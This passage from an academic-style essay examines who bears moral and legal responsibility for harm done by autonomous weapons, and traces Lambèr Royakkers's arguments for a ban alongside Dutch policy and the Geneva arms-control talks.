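Some philosophers describe this kind of acceptance as a *moral gambit* and set a stricter test. Responsibility is *meaningful*, they argue, only if the blame is justified and fair and the person accepts it as a judgement on her own moral character, not just as something that comes with her rank. This conflicts with Champagne and Tonkens's suggestion that accepting blame should be a condition of holding high office. The philosophers who set this test would allow the gambit for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones, because the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. On this view, even enemy soldiers who are legitimate targets can expect that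 anyone who kills them does so intentionally.

The objection may rule out too much. An officer who orders artillery fire also gambles with other people's lives, and hardly anyone thinks that this alone makes artillery impermissible. The objection also needs the premise that nobody can estimate or limit the autonomous weapon's errors well enough. That premise is plausible for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, but less so for one that stopped learning before it was tested and attacks only ships in a small, closed area.

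The blank check also depends on someone enforcing it. Champagne and Tonkens expect the prospect of punishment to make officers careful. But when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody, even though humans had made every decision. If punishment were certain, officers might refuse to use a robot even where it would endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives.

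### What the commander does control

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a better foundation for the commander's responsibility because he keeps the requirement of control. He says that a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not occur without that order.

An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound controls whether the compound is bombed. If she instead orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control whether it bombs a particular lorry, since in similar situations it might have selected another target or none. But she does control whether the weapon is out on patrol, where it may or may not bomb something. She therefore controls a risk, and Himmelreich argues that she can be responsible for taking it.

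Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Because the commander may have good intentions, Himmelreich also compares her to a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to justify the decision and perhaps apologise, but is not necessarily to blame.

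Himmelreich's general outcome is less informative than it sounds, because a weapon on patrol will always bomb either something or nothing. Controlling this outcome therefore amounts to controlling whether to deploy the weapon. That is still enough to support Royakkers and Olsthoorn's original claim that someone always decides on deployment, without requiring anyone to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does.

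Himmelreich also thinks commanders will usually meet the knowledge condition, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and armies test weapons to find out how often. This is convincing for ordinary errors of identification but harder to accept for the weapon that learned to attack vehicles near a bridge. The officer knew *something* could go wrong, but this is true of almost any action. Himmelreich does not settle how improbable an outcome must be before it falls outside the risk the commander took.

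He also claims less than Champagne and Tonkens do. The commander is *answerable*, meaning that others may demand that she justify the risk, but she is *blameworthy* only if she was, for example, negligent or reckless. If the harm resulted from unforeseen learning, the family's relatives could question her, but there might be nobody to blame.

### Shared responsibility

Miller denies that the unpredictability of learning weapons creates a gap in moral responsibility. If politicians and commanders use a weapon that they know, or should know, may behave unpredictably, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share this responsibility. Like Royakkers and Olsthoorn, he appeals to the precautionary principle, but he applies it to the decision to deploy a weapon as well as to its design.

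Miller uses *collective responsibility* to mean that each person is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. He does not mean that an organisation is guilty over and above its members. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the drone's video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They act together towards a shared end, so they are jointly responsible for the man's death.

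Miller's account suits a drone crew better than a supply chain. The engineer who designed the heat sensor five years earlier shares no plan with the officer who patrols the road. The engineer may share the general aim of producing a weapon that works, but if that is enough, hundreds of people become jointly responsible for what happened to the lorry. Miller's account prevents them from avoiding responsibility by pointing to one another, but investigators would still have to decide how much blame, if any, each deserves.

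### Where the law gives a different answer

Miller accepts that there can be a *legal* gap. Command responsibility in law is narrower than the principle Royakkers and Olsthoorn draw from it. It usually applies when subordinates commit crimes that their superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Because a robot has no intentions, as Miller notes, it cannot commit a crime, so strictly speaking the commander has no crime to prevent.

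Other duties of command fit machines just as poorly. *Command Responsibility* (2021) cites article 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires commanders to ensure that their subordinates are aware of their legal obligations, but an officer cannot explain these obligations to a robot.

Courts can still convict a commander for her own acts, such as giving an unlawful order. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who never read the manufacturer's warning about dusk may be morally negligent without being a war criminal. A strict liability law, by contrast, can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a faulty sensor even if the manufacturer was careful.

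*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) calls for rethinking the main pillars of the legal framework, so that accountability gaps do not become inevitable and responsibility does not fall on the wrong people. Miller proposes redesigning military roles. An army can create new duties, discipline those who neglect them and, in his view, make them moral duties too. He also sees a case for holding whole units criminally liable for some jointly caused harms, with heavier penalties for commanders.

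One reason to define such duties clearly is the danger that Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers most pressing, which is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. Suppose the army had required an officer to review what the weapon had learned before each patrol. If she skipped a review that would have revealed the pattern near the bridge, she would be at fault for the family's deaths. If she did the review properly and still missed the pattern, she would have done her duty, and the responsibility gap would remain.

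## Why does he want a ban, and how does that fit the Dutch and international debate?

Royakkers called for a ban on autonomous weapons both before and after he and Olsthoorn argued that commanding officers are normally responsible for them. Unclear responsibility is one of at least five reasons he has given, and most of the others would hold even if an officer were responsible for every killing.

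### His calls for a ban

Royakkers first called for a ban in *Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* (2012), a Rathenau Instituut policy brief based on the book *Overal robots*. In it, he, Daemen and van Est urged the Dutch government to quickly seek an international ban on autonomous armed robots. They argued that international humanitarian law requires someone to be answerable for every unwanted outcome. Because a robot cannot be answerable, they concluded that a human must always decide over life and death. They also described an arms race in robots that are cheap, easy to copy and potentially devastating in the hands of terrorists.

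In *Just Ordinary Robots*, Royakkers and van Est's proposals again include work on an international ban, as well as curbing the spread of armed robots in general. When the book came out, Cursor reported that Royakkers was seriously worried about an arms race in autonomous fighting robots, though he expected robots in the home to pose the greatest danger.

He was blunter in *War without humans*, an undated interview in Technologist, where he said that "Automated killing is absurd" and that humans should always take life-and-death decisions. The interview seems to be from 2016, since he places the 2015 open letter in the previous year.

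In late 2020 Royakkers signed an open letter to the Dutch government, which circulated with its list of names as *Ondertekenaars open brief van wetenschappers over autonome wapens*. The 177 signatories, most of them AI and robotics researchers at Dutch universities, asked the government to support a pre-emptive ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and to promise that the Netherlands would never develop, acquire or deploy them. Royakkers is second on the list, between Frank van Harmelen and Rineke Verbrugge. His profile page at Eindhoven University of Technology lists an opinion piece by the same three, dated 30 November 2020, whose title calls for a preventive ban on the use of "killer robots".

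### What remains of the appeal to responsibility

The 2012 argument is incomplete, because a robot's inability to bear responsibility for a death does not show that nobody bears it. A rifle cannot bear responsibility either, but the soldier who fires it can. Royakkers and his co-authors had a better reason to worry about learning robots, which they expected to cause a responsibility gap, but they wanted to ban all autonomous armed robots, not just those that learn.

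By 2018 Royakkers had largely given up the argument that unclear responsibility justifies a ban. He and Olsthoorn doubted that it was a reason to renounce autonomous robots, and their licensing proposal would be pointless under a complete ban. But two years later he signed a letter warning that it would "often be unclear who is responsible".

Someone can hold both views. Responsibility can be unclear because too many people share it or because an army never settled who answers for what, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn accept both dangers. Merel Noorman, whose work on responsibility practices they rely on, also signed the letter. Someone who believes that armies could assign responsibility properly may still doubt that they will. That doubt is first a reason to make armies assign it, and it supports a ban only if they refuse or fail. Also, not everyone who signs a collective letter shares every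 reason in it.

Concerns about responsibility can also support a ban even if there is no responsibility gap. Royakkers and Olsthoorn mention the philosopher Nikil Mukerji, who argues that only beings capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. A robot is not capable of responsibility, so it should not choose whom to kill, even if a general is responsible for the result. Royakkers and Olsthoorn do not adopt this argument, but it fits Royakkers's public statements better than the claim about gaps does.

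### Telling civilians from fighters

Royakkers told Technologist that a machine's sensors may detect a man but cannot determine whether he is a civilian or a combatant. That would require understanding his intentions and judging what he is likely to do. The problem is worst in wars against insurgents, who often do not look like combatants.

This objection holds regardless of who is responsible for the mistakes, but it depends on the task and the state of the technology. It hardly applies to a weapon that attacks only radar installations, and it would lose its force if machines learned to judge intentions better than soldiers, who sometimes misjudge them too, as the drone crews' diaries showed. The objection is therefore a strong reason to keep today's machines away from villages and cities, but a weak reason to ban every autonomous weapon permanently.

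### Can rules capture ethical judgement?

A more lasting objection is that Arkin's plan to program the laws of war into robots assumes engineers can write an ethical theory as a set of logical statements from which the machine can deduce what to do. Arkin leaves out theories that he accepts do not fit this format, such as virtue ethics, which bases decisions on what a person of good character would do.

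Royakkers and Olsthoorn reply that this changes ethics to suit the machine. They draw on a 2014 paper that Royakkers wrote with the philosopher Anya Topolski, and call non-reducibility the "hallmark of ethics". They concede that rules may settle many situations, but argue that acting well in those that call for judgement is distinctly human.

This concession matters because, if rules settle many situations, an army could restrict its robots to those, such as shooting down incoming missiles. The argument is also aimed at machines that follow explicit rules. A system that has learned from examples works differently, so the limits of rules do not show that it could never match human judgement, though its makers would find it harder to predict what it will do.

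Royakkers and Olsthoorn also cite Johnson and Axinn, who hold that a robot can only mimic moral action because it feels nothing about the seriousness of killing. Their argument applies to learned systems as well. It shows that the robot is not a moral agent, but such a weapon might still kill fewer innocent people than a human soldier would.

### Arkin's case for fewer abuses

That possibility is the core of Arkin's case. Robots do not get angry or want revenge. They have no instinct for self-preservation, so they can hold their fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin adds that they could monitor everyone on the battlefield and report abuses, and that their presence alone might make soldiers behave better.

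Royakkers takes Arkin's argument seriously. In the Technologist interview, he cited research on the war in Iraq which found that abuse of civilians doubled when soldiers felt anger and revenge after losing a comrade. He and Olsthoorn open their 2018 chapter by granting that unmanned systems could reduce such abuse. But they argue that robots cannot yet read social situations well enough to make better ethical decisions than humans.

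A better answer is that much of the benefit does not require autonomy. A remote operator is also out of danger and can wait before firing. Beyond what remote control offers, autonomy removes human emotion from the decision, including both hatred and pity. Whether this would save lives overall is an empirical question that neither Arkin's argument nor the reply to it settles. If it did, supporters of a ban would have to explain why more civilians should die so that humans can make the decisions.

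### Is it inhumane to delegate killing?

Royakkers would probably reply that some things are wrong even if they work. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, quotes him on the open letter: "It is simply inhumane to leave the killing of people to machines." The signatories also called these weapons a threat to human dignity. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the same objection in 2013.

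Royakkers's dignity argument depends less on facts that may change than his other grounds for a ban do. It would apply even if the robot were perfectly accurate and its commander fully responsible. But he states it more than he argues for it. He does not explain why a machine's attack violates the victim's dignity more than a shell fired by an artillery crew that never saw the victim.

The objection also assumes that the machine really decides. The Dutch advisory bodies AIV and CAVV denied this in *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015). In their view, an autonomous weapon responds to what its sensors detect by following rules that people programmed, and makes no choice. That description fits a weapon that homes in on radar signals better than one that has learned from experience whom to treat as a threat.

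### Arms races and proliferation

The remaining argument for a ban is about peace. The signatories of the open letter expected autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for war, make conflicts escalate quickly and start a costly arms race that would leave nobody safer. Together with the worry about terrorists raised in 2012, this makes a case for a ban that does not depend on who is responsible.

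It is also the reason for a ban that depends most on other countries. Terrorists do not sign treaties, and Royakkers and his co-authors wrote in 2012 only that treaties could "perhaps" contain the spread of these robots. A ban could still stop large manufacturers from mass-producing them, which would make them harder to obtain. But cheap remote-controlled drones raise many of the same worries, and they would remain legal under a ban on autonomy.

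### What the Dutch government means by "fully autonomous"

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase *meaningful human control* into the debate in 2013. The organisation is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The phrase appealed to governments and campaigners, partly because each could define it differently.

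The AIV and CAVV defined meaningful human control broadly. They distinguished the narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a particular target, from a wider loop that covers the whole process of planning an attack. Their example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies over an area for a set time and attacks enemy radar installations. Nobody knows in advance which installation it will hit, and nobody can stop the attack. But people have chosen the type of target, the area and the duration, and have weighed the danger to civilians. The AIV and CAVV hold that this can amount to meaningful human control.

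The cabinet adopted this view, as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) records. It distinguished two classes:

- *Autonomous weapons* select and attack targets themselves, but remain under meaningful human control if commanders use them responsibly.
- *Fully autonomous weapons* are not under human control. The cabinet rejected these in advance and counted "killer robots" among them.

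When members of the Socialist Party asked whether human control at the moment of selection and attack was crucial, the cabinet answered no. PAX objected that conditions in war change fast, so the weapon's programmed criteria may be out of date by the time it attacks. The cabinet replied that commanders must take this into account, and that they could lawfully use such a weapon in very few situations.

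The Dutch cabinet uses different terms from Royakkers and Olsthoorn. It accepts what they call an autonomous robot as a weapon if a commander uses it properly. The cabinet could therefore reject killer robots and still permit much of what Royakkers and his co-authors wanted to ban in 2012. The 2020 letter doesn't settle whether those weapons should be banned, because its signatories asked for a ban only on weapons without meaningful human control.

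Royakkers's own scholarship also supports the cabinet's position. In his and Olsthoorn's view, a commander is responsible because of much the same decisions that make up the wider loop. If those decisions are enough for responsibility, Royakkers needs a further reason to say they are not enough for control. Responsibility for a risk may require less control than deciding that a particular person should die, but he and Olsthoorn do not draw this distinction.

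### From rejecting a moratorium to supporting a treaty

In 2016 the Dutch cabinet considered even a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons technically and politically unfeasible. In 2019 it also opposed new rules written only for possible future weapons. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021), Salima Belhaj, then a member of parliament, criticised this as too passive. She wanted a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and guarantee meaningful human control over the rest. She also asked the government to specify which steps in selecting a target a human must carry out. She cited a February 2021 survey in which 59% of Dutch respondents opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons in war, most often because they thought it would cross a moral line.

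The AIV and CAVV changed their advice later in 2021. In the English version of their second report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they urge the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons through a new protocol. They also recommend investing in semi-autonomous weapons if rules ensure meaningful human control. They call a weapon semi-autonomous if people keep some control over it, a broader definition than Royakkers and Olsthoorn's. Whoever decides to use such a weapon must understand the information and the situation well enough to make an informed decision about whether the attack is lawful.

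They suggest that states consider *strict state responsibility*, especially for technical failures. A state would then be responsible for the damage even if it had taken every precaution. Victims of an undetectable sensor fault could claim against the state, though this would not make anyone blameworthy.

The 2021 advice meets part of the open letter's demand, but there is no sign that the letter led to it. The AIV and CAVV cite growth in military activity and investment since 2015. Royakkers was not among the four experts they consulted for the first report, who included Jeroen van den Hoven and Miriam Struyk of PAX. In 2012, he and his co-authors wanted to ban weapons that the AIV and CAVV might allow under regulation.

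### The case against a ban

One objection to a ban is that existing law is enough. The cabinet argued in 2019 that international law applies to new technologies as well as old ones, that these technologies are too diverse for a single treaty, and that extra rules could hold back useful developments. The AIV and CAVV partly agree. They believe humanitarian law already forbids fully autonomous weapons, but they want a protocol to make the prohibition explicit, which is useful where states disagree about what the law requires. For Royakkers, a new rule would do more than clarify existing law. If a machine could one day distinguish civilians from fighters and judge proportionality, existing law might permit it to kill, so anyone who thinks delegating killing is wrong in itself would need a new prohibition.

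A more practical concern is that a ban could put armed forces at a disadvantage. The AIV and CAVV note that humans react too slowly to stop an incoming hypersonic missile. The Dutch armed forces already use the Goalkeeper ship's gun and the Patriot missile system, which can both select and attack targets by themselves under supervision. A ban on all weapons that select their own targets would prohibit both. They would mostly still be allowed if the ban covered only weapons that target people, although the aircraft that Patriots shot down in Iraq had people on board.

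Verification may be the hardest problem, because the difference between a legal and an illegal weapon can lie entirely in its software. Belhaj describes the SGR-A1, a South Korean guard robot with a machine gun. A human currently has to approve each attack, but the robot also has a fully autonomous mode, and an inspector would find the same gun in either case. Belhaj wants Dutch autonomous weapons to record data and send it to a database. This would help the Netherlands check its own forces, but an enemy would probably not share its records. Supporters of a ban can reply that a rule may discourage a practice even if some violations go undetected, but this would do little to reassure a state that fears a rival will cheat.

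### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Experts first met in 2014, and a formal group of government experts has met since 2017. In 2016, according to the Tweede Kamer record, most parties to the treaty, including the Netherlands, wanted such a group to do no more than discuss the issue. The Dutch cabinet named twelve states that wanted additional restrictions.

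Ten years later the balance had changed. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, about 100 of the 128 parties wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and any agreement needed the consent of every party. During the last night, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left open whether it would be binding.

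The Dutch defence ministry was more hopeful. It said in a statement, reported in Blik op nieuws' *Afspraken over autonome wapensystemen stap dichterbij*, that the expert group now has two years to turn existing law into rules and concrete measures, which may include prohibitions. The Netherlands, whose disarmament ambassador had chaired the preceding talks, would have liked a more ambitious agreement and will keep pressing for a binding one, which is a clear change from 2019.

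The ministry is also expanding its use of unmanned systems. Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal* reports that, under the ministry's 2026 white paper, these systems should deliver more than half of the armed forces' operational effects within five years. They need not be autonomous, but the plan makes the question of control more pressing. In September 2026 parliament's defence committee asked how the cabinet deals with the risks of these systems, and the cabinet replied in a letter of 15 October, *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI*.

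Nieuws.nl reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, so the pre-emptive ban Royakkers called for in 2020 is, strictly speaking, no longer possible. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A treaty without the United States and Russia would do little to stop the arms race that Royakkers fears, but it could still commit its members to leaving the decision to kill to humans.
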